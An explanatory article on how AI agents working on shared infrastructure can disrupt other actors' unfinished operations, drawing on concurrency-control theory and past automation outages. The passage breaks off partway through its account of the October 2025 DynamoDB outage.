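# AI agents on shared infrastructure and the unfinished operations they cannot see

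## How an agent can act on a system while someone else's operation is unfinished

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read and change a system. Companies now let agents restart services, cancel jobs, change configurations and edit code on systems where people, scripts and other agents are also working. Much of that other work takes several steps, and between the first and the last the system is in a temporary state. An agent that finds the system in this state may mistake it for a fault and try to repair it.

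In an invented example, a company runs one primary database and three replicas, which are copies that answer read requests. At 14:00 an engineer takes replica 2 out of service to rebuild it. She stops the database program, empties its data directory and starts copying fresh data from the primary, which will take about forty minutes. At 14:18 an alarm fires because replica 2 has not responded for too long. An agent instructed to keep the service healthy picks up the alarm. It finds the server reachable, the disk in order and a clean shutdown in the log, concludes that the database stopped and was never restarted, and starts it at 14:20. The database program opens a directory that has only half its files and is still being filled. The engineer has to start the rebuild again, and if the replica has handled any customer requests in the meantime, some of the results were wrong.

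Every observation the agent made was true. It lacked one fact: someone had stopped the database on purpose and was still busy with it.

The engineer's side of this follows real practice, as in *Scale Down Patroni*, the procedure that the software-hosting company GitLab uses to take a database replica out of service. Staff first switch off a configuration program that would overwrite their change. They then direct connections away from the replica, wait for the existing ones to close and stop the database. Stopping it sets off alarms although nothing is wrong, so staff silence them beforehand or warn the engineer on call.

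Some agents can already change live systems. Microsoft sells an agent for keeping online services running, and according to Microsoft's *Run modes*, it can either propose a restart for a person to approve or restart the service immediately and report afterwards. Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents, but incident response plans let the agent act without approval by default. When Microsoft made the agent generally available in 2026, it reported more than 1,300 of them on its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated, though a person may well have approved some of those fixes. Research prototypes are usually more limited. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models for operations work and found that 14 only advise, six investigate without changing anything, and two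 can change a live system.

### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI engineer Bolin describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works. A program sends the model a prompt containing the instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. Each new prompt begins with the exact text of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If the working directory changes midway, Codex therefore appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier message.

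Tool calls are an agent's only channel to the outside. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an agent reads some state $x$ and gets the value $v_0$, it will keep treating $x$ as $v_0$ in later steps, even after someone has changed it to $v_1$. The agent learns of the change when it reads $x$ again or when the surrounding software sends it a message.

In practice, agent software can remove parts of an agent's context. Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) documents agent software that deleted a third of all tool results while the context was 93% empty, choosing them by position rather than value. Deleting can also help. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that filled in expense forms did better with only its last five tool calls than with its full history.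 The proposed explanation is that older results described form states that no longer held. But deleting an old value does not give the agent the new one, the most recent reading can also be out of date, and a deleted line may have been the one that mentioned the maintenance.

### Actors, controllers and conflicts

An *actor* is any person, script, controller or agent that can change a system. *Shared infrastructure* means the servers, clusters, databases, networks or repositories that several actors can change. In *Position*, a paper on systems with several agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the shared environment by who can write to it, so it includes a file or mailbox that others can alter but not an agent's own context. They expect much less trouble when agents work on separate inputs.

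A *controller* is a program that repeatedly compares a system with its declared state and changes the system to match. Kubernetes' *Controllers* gives the example of a thermostat, which turns heating on or off until the room reaches the temperature someone set. Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines, called a cluster. With many controllers at work, a cluster may never reach a stable state, so an agent can't count on finding a time when nothing is changing.

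The rebuild in the example is an *operation in progress*, a change of several steps that has started but not finished. When actors overlap, one may rely on a *stale read*, a value that has changed since the actor read it. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a program that relies on the network addresses in a configuration file while another agent updates the file for new infrastructure. Overlap can also cause a *lost update*, in which one actor overwrites another's change without having seen it. For example, two agents open the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file, and whichever saves last erases the other's work.

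Both depend on the *conflict window*, the time between reading a state and acting on it, during which others can change it. Yang and colleagues point out that tool calls take milliseconds, while the model's inference takes seconds to minutes. Suppose other actors change a resource twice an hour, at random moments. The chance of at least one change within a window of $w$ hours is $1 - e^{-2w}$. This is about 0.003% for a script that reads and writes within 50 milliseconds, and about 9.5% for an agent that spends three minutes on inference before it acts.

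Many of these changes do no harm. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has read that a data snapshot is validated and is about to promote it. If someone updates an audit field in the meantime, the promotion is still fine, but if a new validation fails, the promotion is now a mistake. The snapshot's version number rises in both cases.

An agent can have up-to-date information about a system and still not know that someone else is working on it. In the replica example, the agent's information was at most minutes old and still correct, and a second check just before the restart would again have shown that the replica was stopped. A version check, which allows a write only if the target still has the version the writer read, might also have passed.

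### Four ways an operation can be invisible

Sometimes nobody has recorded the operation. For example, an engineer might log in, stop the database and tell only the colleague at the next desk. An agent could then search thoroughly and still find no record of the operation.

Probably more often, a record exists but the agent cannot read it. GitLab asks its staff to remove replicas under a change request, a ticket that describes the planned work. An agent that can reach the monitoring system and the restart command, but not the tickets, cannot see that request. The same applies to work recorded in a change calendar or a chat channel. Permission to restart a service is separate from permission to read about it, and an administrator can easily grant the first without thinking of the second.

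An agent may also fail to read records that it has access to. In GitLab's procedure, staff give a written reason with the ticket number in the command that switches off the configuration program, and they mark the replica as unfit for promotion and load balancing in the replica's configuration file. An agent with access to the server could open that file, but it will do so only if something prompts it to look beyond the process, the disk and the log.

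Some evidence suggests that models are poor judges of when to look again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had fetched some information and time had then passed. They asked people whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had, and compared 18 models' choices with the human verdicts that were clear. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none passed 65% with a timestamp on every message. Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. These percentages are a weak guide to the best agents of late 2026, because the study tested models from 2025 or earlier, in conversations rather than on servers, and further training on similar examples greatly raised the smaller models' scores. Still,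 the study shows the failure at issue here, since the models mostly failed to use the elapsed time even when they were given timestamps.

Finally, the operation may begin after the agent has looked. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty rollout had left three services on a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a canary (a trial copy that later takes a small share of live traffic) for one of those services, using whatever image the service was running. A listed what was on the cluster and found the three affected services. At 4.5 seconds B read the image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image and would raise no alarm until customers reached it. A's final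 check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident, so looking again was not enough by itself to prevent the error.

It matters which of the four is at work because their remedies have little in common. Wider access won't help an agent find an operation that nobody wrote down. If the agent reads a well-kept ticket system carefully at 14:00, it can still disrupt a rebuild that starts at 14:02. To prevent that, it has to check again as it acts, or hold a lock or lease that keeps others out.

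### Why the state of a system does not show intent

An agent usually can't tell from the system itself that someone is in the middle of an operation. For example, a server doesn't respond to a health check whether it crashed or an engineer stopped it.

Developers of older automation met this problem long ago, and in two products they gave people a way to declare their intent instead of relying on the software to infer it from the system's state. Patroni manages groups of PostgreSQL databases and promotes a replica when the primary fails. Patroni's *Pause/Resume mode for the cluster* says that during major upgrades or repairs of corrupted data, staff often start and stop databases "for reasons unknown to Patroni". Its developers therefore added a pause mode, in which Patroni does not start a database that it finds stopped. Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling, which keeps a group of servers at a chosen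 size, replaces a server that a user stopped by hand. AWS's *Troubleshoot unhealthy instances in Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* advises putting the server on standby first. According to AWS's *Temporarily remove instances from your Auto Scaling group*, people can stop or reboot a server in that state without the program terminating it.

A declared state, such as the one Kubernetes controllers work from, only partly helps an agent recognize an unfinished operation. If the declaration specifies three replicas and two are running, either something broke or someone is halfway through a change. The agent can't tell which from the declaration alone, because it specifies the system's intended state but not who is currently changing the system to reach it.

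This section concerns work that somebody else has under way. If an agent deletes a database because its instructions were wrong, and nobody else is working there, that is a different kind of failure, which knowing about other people's operations would not have prevented. Mistaken deletions long predate agents. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces an outage of many hours to an accidental removal of data from the primary database server, which affected roughly 5,000 projects. Tighter permissions and working backups are the usual protection against such losses.

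### How an agent differs from a script and from a colleague

Scripts and controllers also disrupt unfinished work, which is why GitLab's staff switch one off before they touch a replica. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) observes that fixed automation handles only the conditions its developers anticipated. An agent can reason about ambiguous situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which is the reason to use one, but this also makes its actions much harder for engineers working on the same system to predict.

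Lyu and colleagues name three properties of agents that make this problem harder. Agents search entire repositories and list everything in a part of a cluster, so much of what they read can go out of date. They form their plans as they work, so often nobody can say in advance what they will change. They can also spend minutes on inference between steps.

The switches engineers use to pause ordinary automation may not stop an agent. Patroni's pause mode stops Patroni from restarting a database automatically, but it still permits manual restarts. If an agent used the same restart command as a human administrator, Patroni would presumably treat the restart as manual and allow it.

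An agent mostly lacks the hearsay that a human colleague picks up. An on-call engineer may have heard about the rebuild at the morning meeting or seen a message about it over lunch. People miss such messages too, but an agent isn't part of the conversation at all unless someone connects it. Li and colleagues liken today's operations agents to "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident", since the software around them discards what they learned when the incident ends. Their own system keeps notes on past faults and resolves recurring ones in about half the time, but the agent could not have learned about this afternoon's rebuild from such notes.

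Asking a person for approval brings back some of that hearsay, provided the right person gets the question. The sample request in Microsoft's documentation includes a slow service, with the slowness attributed to high memory use, a proposed restart and a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. It doesn't include who else is working on the service, so the approver has to know that already.

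## What concurrency theory requires of anyone who changes shared state

In *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) use a bank transfer to illustrate a half-finished change. After the program debits one account and before it credits the other, some money seems to have vanished. They call this temporary inconsistency and treat it as inherent, because a change of several steps has to pass through it. A database can, however, prevent conflicts, in which another program acts on the accounts during that instant and leaves them permanently wrong.

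Their unit of work is the *transaction*, a series of steps that takes the system from one consistent state to another if nothing else runs at the same time. A state is consistent if it satisfies certain rules, for example that a transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged. Eswaran and colleagues remark that people rarely write these rules down, although every program relies on them. The engineer's replica rebuild is a transaction in this sense because the replica works before and after it, but not in between.

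### Serializability and the test for cycles

Suppose two values, A and B, must always be equal, and both start at 50. Transaction T1 adds 100 to A and then 100 to B. Transaction T2 doubles A and then doubles B. If T1 goes first, both values end at 300, and if T2 goes first, both end at 200. But if T2 runs between the two steps of T1, A goes from 50 to 150 to 300, while B goes from 50 to 100 to 200. The values now differ, which could not happen if one transaction finished before the other started.

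Concurrent work has *serializability* if it ends as it would have if the actors had gone one at a time, in some order. Any order will do, so 200 and 300 are both correct results here. In the replica example, both orders would have been harmless, because an agent that acted before the engineer started or after she finished would have found a running database and left it alone.

To test for serializability, one looks at which actor must come before which. Lyu and colleagues list the three dependencies that matter:

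- **Write then read:** X writes a value and Y reads it.
- **Write then write:** X writes a value and Y replaces it.
- **Read then overwritten:** X reads a value and Y replaces it afterwards. X saw the old value, so X belongs before Y.

Each dependency gives an arrow from X to Y. If the arrows form no cycle, the actors can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, and the concurrent run is equivalent to running them one at a time in that order. A cycle would require X to come both before and after Y. The test is slightly too strict, because a few runs with a cycle are serializable anyway. In the example with A and B, A gives an arrow from T1 to T2 and B gives one from T2 to T1, which form a cycle.

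A lost update fails the same test. Suppose a service has a limit of 10 servers. An agent reads the limit and decides to add four, while an engineer reads it and decides to add six for another reason. The agent writes 14, then the engineer writes 16. If one had finished before the other started, the limit would be 20. Each read the 10 before the other replaced it, so there are arrows in both directions between them.

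*Write skew* is harder to notice because nobody overwrites anything. Suppose at least two of three replicas must stay up. An agent and an engineer each check and see all three running. The agent then stops replica 1 to clear its disk, and the engineer stops replica 2 for an upgrade, which leaves only one running. If either had checked after the other's replica stopped, they would have seen two running and stopped nothing.

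The canary case that Lyu and colleagues recorded also has this form. Agent A listed the services before B created the canary, and B read the software image before A repaired it. That gives two read-then-overwritten arrows, one in each direction. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each its own objects to write to would not have helped. Eswaran and colleagues considered dividing up the data in advance but dropped the idea, because one usually can't tell exactly which data a transaction will use.

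### Two-phase locking

A lock is a claim on a resource that makes others wait, but taking locks is not enough. Suppose T1 locks A, adds 100, releases A and only then requests a lock on B. Before T1 gets that lock, T2 can lock both values, double them and release them. Both transactions held the right lock at every step, but the result is still 300 and 200.

Eswaran and colleagues therefore require a transaction to lock every item before touching it and to take no new locks once it has released one. The transaction first collects locks and then releases them, which is why the rule is called *two-phase locking*. Under this rule, T1 has to obtain the lock on B before releasing the lock on A. T2 waits, and both values end at 300.

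The proof compares when each transaction first releases a lock. If an arrow runs from X to Y because of some item, X released that item before Y locked it. When Y locked the item, X had therefore already made its first release, but Y had not, because it was still acquiring locks. Every arrow therefore runs from a transaction with an earlier first release to one with a later first release, so the arrows can't form a cycle.

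The rule also leads to waiting, and sometimes to *deadlock*, where two transactions each hold a lock the other needs. The database then has to cancel one of them and undo its changes. Eswaran and colleagues advise keeping the locks on changed items until the transaction ends so that this is possible. Lyu and colleagues point out that this fails on live infrastructure, where the cancelled agent's commands have already taken effect and the locking system cannot reverse them. Agents also make the waiting much longer because they hold their locks through minutes of inference.

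Locking only the records that already exist can miss a conflict. Suppose a program locks all the accounts in the town of Napa, adds up their balances and compares the sum with a recorded total. If someone opens another Napa account and raises the recorded total before the program reads that total, the comparison fails, although none of the locked accounts has changed. Eswaran and colleagues call the new account a *phantom*. They propose locking the condition "location is Napa", which covers accounts that don't exist yet. No program can decide in every case whether two arbitrary conditions overlap, so they allow only simple comparisons. The canary was a phantom for agent A, and locks on the existing services would not have stopped B from creating it.

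### Optimistic control and version checks

If conflicts are rare, most locking is wasted effort. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, illustrate this with two processes that each pick one of $n$ items at random. They need a lock only about once in every $n$ transactions. The paper proposes letting transactions run without locks and checking for conflicts at the end, in three phases:

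1. In the read phase, the transaction reads freely but makes its changes on private copies. The system records what it has read and what it intends to write.
2. In the validation phase, the system compares what the transaction read with what others have written since it began. If the two overlap, it discards the private copies and the transaction starts again.
3. In the write phase, the private copies replace the shared ones.

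This catches the write skew with the replicas. If the engineer finishes second, validation fails because her transaction read the status of replica 1 before the agent changed it. She starts over and sees only two replicas running.

Kung and Robinson assume that very long read phases are rare. Their system keeps a limited history of other transactions' writes and automatically fails any transaction that began before that history starts. If a transaction keeps failing, the system eventually shuts out all others while that one runs, which amounts to locking the whole database against writes. But long read phases are normal for an agent that spends minutes on inference. Agents also can't make every change in a private copy first. They can edit code on a separate branch and merge it later, but they can't restart a server privately and publish the restart afterwards.

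The simplest form of optimistic control is a version check. Suppose the server limit of 10 is at version 7 when the agent and the engineer both read it. The agent asks to write 14 on condition that the version is still 7. The write succeeds and the version becomes 8. When the engineer asks to write 16 on the same condition, her write fails because the version is now 8. She reads the limit again, finds 14 and writes 20.

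Agents need to compare versions as well as values, because a replica that was stopped, started and stopped again for a different reason still has the value "stopped". Checking only the version of the item being written doesn't prevent write skew, because each actor writes to an item that nobody else has changed. Yang and colleagues discuss letting agents work from a consistent snapshot of the environment while others continue to write, then checking for conflicts at the end. That check would also have to cover what the agent read.

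### Leases

An actor that crashes while holding a lock can block everyone else indefinitely. A lease avoids this by expiring after a set time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the mechanism for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program file with a 10-second lease. During that time it can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If someone wants to install a new version and the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire before allowing the change.

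A short lease limits this waiting but requires more renewals. Using measurements from a system called V, Gray and Cheriton found that a 10-second term increased the total load on the server by less than 5% compared with leases that never expired. That result was for files that people read often and seldom changed.

Leases depend on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, or the holder's runs slow, the server may allow a write while the holder still counts on its lease. For agents, the length of inference is probably a bigger problem. An agent can't renew a 10-second lease itself while it waits three minutes for the model's next output, so the program around it would have to renew it. But those renewals only show that the program is running, so an agent that went off track an hour ago may still hold the lease.

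### Why the check must happen at the moment of the write

Kleppmann (2016) describes how a lease, or time-limited lock, can fail to prevent conflicting writes even if the service that issues it works perfectly. A program obtains a lease on a file, reads the file and prepares a change. Then it pauses, perhaps while its memory manager frees up space, which can occasionally take minutes. The lease expires, and another program obtains it and changes the file. The first program then resumes and overwrites that change with its own outdated version. The database HBase once had this bug.

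Kleppmann explains that checking the lease again just before writing doesn't work, because the program can pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write after the program has sent it. In an incident at the code-hosting company GitHub, messages arrived about 90 seconds late. A check that went stale before the write also contributed to the 2025 outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database service.

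A condition that an agent checks for itself can change before the agent acts. The agent may find no maintenance notice and send a restart command, but someone could have started maintenance in the seconds between. The condition is certain to hold at the time of the write only if the component that carries out the write also tests it, in one step that nothing can interrupt. Kung and Robinson's first design does this by putting validation and the write phase in a section of the program that only one transaction can enter at a time.

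Kleppmann's solution for leases is the *fencing token*, a number that increases with each new lease. Client 1 obtains a lease with token 33, then pauses until the lease has expired. Client 2 obtains the next lease, with token 34, and writes to the storage, which records the token. When client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage rejects it because it has already processed a write with a higher token.

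The storage rejects the write with token 33 only if it has already received token 34. If that write had arrived when client 2 had only read the file, the storage might not have received token 34 and would have accepted the write. Client 2 would then have overwritten that change without having read it. Kleppmann asks clients to send the token with every access under the lock, so the storage would already have received 34 when client 2 read the file.

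The storage itself has to check each client's token. In a demonstration by etcd, a data store that also offers locks and leases, a storage program checks a client program's token and rejects the client if its lease has expired. Many resources have no such check, which is one of the objections raised by antirez (2016), the designer of Redlock, a locking method that Kleppmann had criticized. He writes that people often use locks because they have no other control over the resource, for instance when they call an outside service or move physical objects. He also doubts that a store needs a strong lock at all if it can reject outdated writes.

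An ordinary restart command has no field for a token, so antirez's point is fair for operations work, though an expired lease is still no safer. To get the protection, a company would have to send all such commands through a gateway that checks tokens, and close the other routes. Kleppmann suggests first asking what happens if the lock fails. If two agents investigate the same alarm, the company pays twice for the same work. The gateway is worth building only if a failed lock could lose data, for example by letting both agents repair the same database.

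### Sagas and compensation

Some work takes too long to hold locks throughout. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting it into a *saga*, a series of smaller transactions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ that each take effect immediately. Each transaction $T_i$ has a compensation $C_i$, prepared in advance, that undoes it. If $T_4$ fails, the system runs $C_3$, then $C_2$, then $C_1$.

Other actors can see the effects of each step in a saga as soon as the step finishes, which may be long before the saga ends. Most infrastructure operations work this way, even if nobody calls them sagas. When the engineer takes her replica out of service and stops its database, each step takes effect immediately and is visible to everyone. Compensation lets her undo the steps if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show an agent that the database is stopped as part of a longer, unfinished procedure.

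Compensation can also destroy other people's work. Suppose a saga raises the server limit from 10 to 14, an engineer then adds six to make 20, and a later step of the saga fails. A compensation that sets the limit back to 10 erases her increase, while one that subtracts four preserves it and leaves the limit at 16. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, every write registers its inverse before it runs. For a Kubernetes change, the inverse is to reapply the settings that the change displaced. The system also tracks the order of writes so it can undo and redo them in the right sequence. Some steps, such as sending an email or deleting data without a copy, have no inverse.

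### The conflict window in numbers

Suppose changes that matter to an agent's decision arrive at random at an average rate $r$, and the agent acts a time $T$ after reading. Divide $T$ into $n$ short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about $rT/n$, so the chance that all of them stay clear is about $(1 - rT/n)^n$. As the slices get shorter, this approaches $e^{-rT}$. The chance of at least one change, estimated earlier for two changes an hour, is therefore

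$$P = 1 - e^{-rT}.$$

At six changes an hour, the risk that another change lands between the agent's check and its write is about 0.008% if the gap is 50 milliseconds and 39% if it is five minutes. Checking just before the write is therefore useful, even though it guarantees nothing. The gap is only milliseconds if the agent puts its final check and its write in one script. The risk rises to about 3.3% if they are in consecutive tool calls with 20 seconds of inference between them.

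The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much work optimistic control takes. An attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-rT}$, so an agent needs $e^{rT}$ attempts on average if each one takes the same time and runs to the end before failing. At six changes an hour, that is about 1.6 attempts if each takes five minutes. If each takes half an hour, it is about 20 attempts, or ten hours of work.

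All of this assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate. Gray and Cheriton made the same assumption about file access and found that real access came in bursts. If the six changes an hour come in a single burst, on average once an hour, the chance that a randomly timed five-minute window contains a burst is only about 8%. But an agent that responds to alarms tends to act during incidents, when other people are also making changes. During an incident with one change a minute, the risk over five minutes is more than 99%, so a rate averaged over the whole day can badly understate the risk for such an agent.

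The formula also leaves out operations that had already begun when the agent looked. If a 40-minute rebuild starts at random about once a day, there is a 2.7% chance that one is under way at any given moment. The chance is far higher if the rebuild itself set off the alarm. Faster inference shrinks the conflict window but doesn't reduce this risk, which remains even if the agent acts within 50 milliseconds of reading.

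### Where the guarantees stop

Two-phase locking protects its users only if everyone follows it, including users they don't know about. Eswaran and colleagues prove this with a small example. One transaction correctly locks an item, reads it, writes it and releases it. Between the read and the write, another transaction changes the item without locking it, and the first transaction overwrites that change. A lock service that only agents use therefore protects agents from each other, but it doesn't protect an engineer who logs in to a server directly or an older script that doesn't use the service.

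<br>

When a lock holder goes silent, other processes can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. Kleppmann writes that timeouts "are just a guess that something is wrong". Processes that wait for the holder may wait forever, but if they take over, they and the holder may both be working at once. An agent that finds a maintenance notice from last month is in the same position, since the engineer who posted it may have forgotten to remove it or may still need it.

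Fencing tokens stop the old holder's late writes, but they don't finish or undo the work it had already done. If the engineer's lease on the replica runs out halfway through copying, the next holder gets a valid token and a directory with half its files. A database would normally use its log to undo the unfinished transaction, but on a server someone has to find out how far the copying got.

A request that times out leaves a similar doubt, because the system may have carried it out and lost only the reply. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes that are safe to repeat from those that are not. Setting the server limit to 14 twice has the same effect as setting it once, if nobody else changes it in between, but repeating a request to create a server may produce two servers.

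### Do failures among agents come from concurrency?

In a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor coordination between agents are concurrency problems. An agent's inference takes a long time, and other agents can invalidate what it has read before it finishes, so the result can be wrong even if every agent reasoned correctly. In one example, agent A sends out a plan, B sends a correction, and C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. This looks like a communication failure, but it is also a stale read, because C acted on a plan that B had already corrected. They don't expect better models to solve the problem, because a conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows.

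Good evidence shows that such conflicts occur when nothing prevents them. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at the same time, and in all 20 trials some of their work disappeared without warning. But the test was set up to produce conflicts, so it can't show how common they are in ordinary use.

To estimate that, Yang and colleagues reinterpret failure counts from other studies. One is *Silo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that each hold only part of the information a task requires. Yang and colleagues blame a missing synchronization barrier, a point where every agent waits for the rest, for the 37.2% of failures in which agents submitted an answer too early, and conflicting states for another 29.9% in which agents failed to agree. From MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, they take inter-agent misalignment, which accounts for 36.9%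 of failures, and trace it to stale reads and inconsistent state.

These attributions are much less convincing than the examples. *Silo-Bench* instead concludes from its own 1,620 experiments that the agents exchanged information readily but failed to combine what they had received. *ToMAS* (2026) gives the same account in its review of earlier work. A barrier would make an agent wait for the missing pieces, but the agent could still combine them wrongly.

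The MAST category is also very broad. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same list, puts 32.3% of failures in it. Actions that contradicted the agent's own stated reasoning account for 13.2 percentage points, drifting from the task for 7.4, and not asking for clarification for 6.8. Ignored input and withheld information, which seem closest to a stale view of the world, account for only 2.7 together. A stale read could still have caused some of the other failures, since the labels describe how an agent behaved and not why. But the figures don't support counting the whole category as concurrency failures.

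Locks don't resolve conflicts between goals. Suppose one agent is told to keep costs down and sets the server limit to 10, while another is told to keep the service fast and sets it to 20. With perfect locking, they take turns changing the limit back and forth all day. Their changes are serializable, but someone still has to decide which goal comes first.

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to run the same agents on the same tasks without overlap, since any remaining failures can't come from concurrency. Yang and colleagues cite a result that comes close to this, from a system of coding agents called CAID. Agents that shared one workspace succeeded on 55.5% of tasks, while agents with separate workspaces and a check at the merge succeeded on 63.3%, so separating them removed roughly a sixth of the failures. A single agent succeeded on 57.2%.

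## Outage reports in which automation disrupted work in progress

None of the outages below involved an AI agent. The automation followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out afterwards what it had read and why it had acted.

### Reddit in 2016

Reddit uses an autoscaler, a program that adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. In 2016, every server registered itself in ZooKeeper, a data store through which programs coordinate, and the autoscaler used those registrations to identify and replace servers that seemed unhealthy. On 11 August, engineers were moving this data to a new ZooKeeper cluster. According to Williams in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, they planned to stop the autoscaler, have each server register with the new cluster, point the autoscaler there too, and restart it.

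The engineers had redirected about a third of Reddit's servers when Puppet, a configuration program that ran every half hour, restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, so it treated the servers that had moved as unhealthy and terminated them. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* quotes Reddit's head of infrastructure, who wrote that this took 16 seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

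The autoscaler soon brought up new servers, but some of those it had terminated were caches, and their replacements started empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the database replicas, which couldn't handle them. O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier* reports about 90 minutes offline and another 90 minutes of degraded service.

The Register reported that staff had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package management system had switched it back on. Reddit's engineers say the system switched off and back on was the autoscaler. Restarting ZooKeeper would not have terminated any servers, because it only stores data.

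Puppet could detect that the autoscaler was stopped, but not that engineers had stopped it on purpose. GitLab's procedure for removing a database replica avoids this problem by having staff switch off the configuration program first. The plan Williams describes has no such step, so it could only work if the engineers finished between two Puppet runs. With a run every 30 minutes, a ten-minute job has a one-in-three chance of overlapping a run, and a job longer than 30 minutes is certain to overlap one.

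Williams concludes that a program that terminates servers should first check whether it is about to terminate a large share of them. At the time of his talk, Reddit was building an autoscaler that cannot act on many servers at once and that checks whether the service on each server works. The limit is useful because it works even if the autoscaler has no information about the migration. It would have reduced the damage, though the old autoscaler could still have terminated a few healthy servers. Williams also mentions a simpler safeguard, an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, which would have made the restarted program quit at once.

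Earlier that year, another repair mechanism at Reddit had treated a temporary state as damage. A news event drew so many comments to one thread that it slowed comment processing across the site, so staff moved the thread to its own queue. Earlier comments were still waiting in the old queue, so the new queue received replies to comments that the site had not yet processed. The site's software detected this inconsistency and kept adding requests to recompute the thread. These requests filled the message system's memory, and staff had to restart it, which deleted every message in it, including those for unrelated work. Reddit now limits the size of each queue. The missing comments would presumably have appeared without any repair if staff had left the thread alone until the old queue was empty.

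### Restarts and shutdowns that are safe only one at a time

Parse.ly, an analytics company, lost its real-time data for about three hours on 9 June 2016. It managed more than 200 servers with Chef, a program that distributes configuration changes and restarts the affected services. One of its ZooKeeper clusters had three nodes in three data centers and could answer requests only while at least two were running. A routine Chef run restarted two nodes at once, so the cluster stopped answering. The services that relied on it failed and could not recover on their own.

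No hardware had failed, and monitoring showed nothing wrong except the alarms on data delivery. Engineers restarted machines, with no apparent effect. After about an hour and a half, they still did not know the cause and decided to clear a few hours of data from the live systems and start everything from scratch. They later rebuilt the missing data, so customers received all of it, but late.

Each restart was a short operation in progress, and the other one began before it had finished. Parse.ly had relied on Chef's staggered schedule to prevent this, with one server running Chef at ten minutes past the hour, for example, and another at 35 minutes past. Its report points out that with hundreds of servers, some runs are likely to coincide even at random minutes. With more than 60 servers, two are in fact certain to share a minute, but this only matters if they belong to the same cluster. For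 three nodes with randomly chosen minutes, the chance that at least two share one is

$$1 - \frac{59}{60}\cdot\frac{58}{60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

A company with 20 such clusters would have about a 64% chance of a shared minute in at least one of them.

Even if each Chef run had checked that the other two nodes were up, two runs that checked at the same moment would both have found three working nodes and gone ahead. This is the write skew from the earlier example with three replicas. Parse.ly decided to keep distributing configuration changes automatically but to separate them from restarts, for instance by queuing restarts for an engineer to carry out or approve. That works if the engineer handles the restarts one at a time and waits for each node to come back.

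According to Google Cloud (2019), software that automates data center maintenance at Google started a planned maintenance event in a single location at 11:45 Pacific time on 2 June 2019. Its list of what to stop there included clusters that ran the network's control software. Those clusters also held control jobs for other locations, and the maintenance software stopped them all.

Every job had a label saying how to handle it during maintenance, and the network control jobs were labelled "stop". Google calls this and a second configuration error "normally-benign". The labels set what the software could do to each job, but stopping one was safe only if enough others were still running, and a bug let the software stop several independent clusters at once. This case fits less well than the others because the unfinished operation was the automation's own.

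Google had designed the network to keep running for a while without its control software, and it did so for several minutes. Then the routes between the affected locations disappeared and the remaining links became congested. Engineers got an alert within two minutes, but their debugging tools competed for bandwidth on the same congested network. They found the cause and halted the maintenance software at 13:01. By then the control software had lost its configuration data. Engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it, and full service returned at 16:10. Computing instances in four regions were unreachable during the outage.

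Google kept the maintenance software off until it had safeguards against stopping jobs in several locations at once. It also planned to make the cluster management software reject such requests "regardless of origin". The second change is stronger because it doesn't depend on the requesting program working correctly, and it would also stop a mistaken command from an engineer or an agent.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

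DynamoDB is a database service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Late on 19 October 2025, DNS stopped returning any addresses for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Programs that needed a new connection, including many of AWS's own services, could not get one.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that normally keep the DNS entries up to date. The DNS Planner regularly writes a plan for spreading traffic over the region's load balancers. Three copies of the DNS Enactor run in separate data center zones, so that updates continue if one fails. Each picks up the latest plan and uses Route 53, AWS's DNS service, to apply it to one endpoint (a name that customers connect to) after another.

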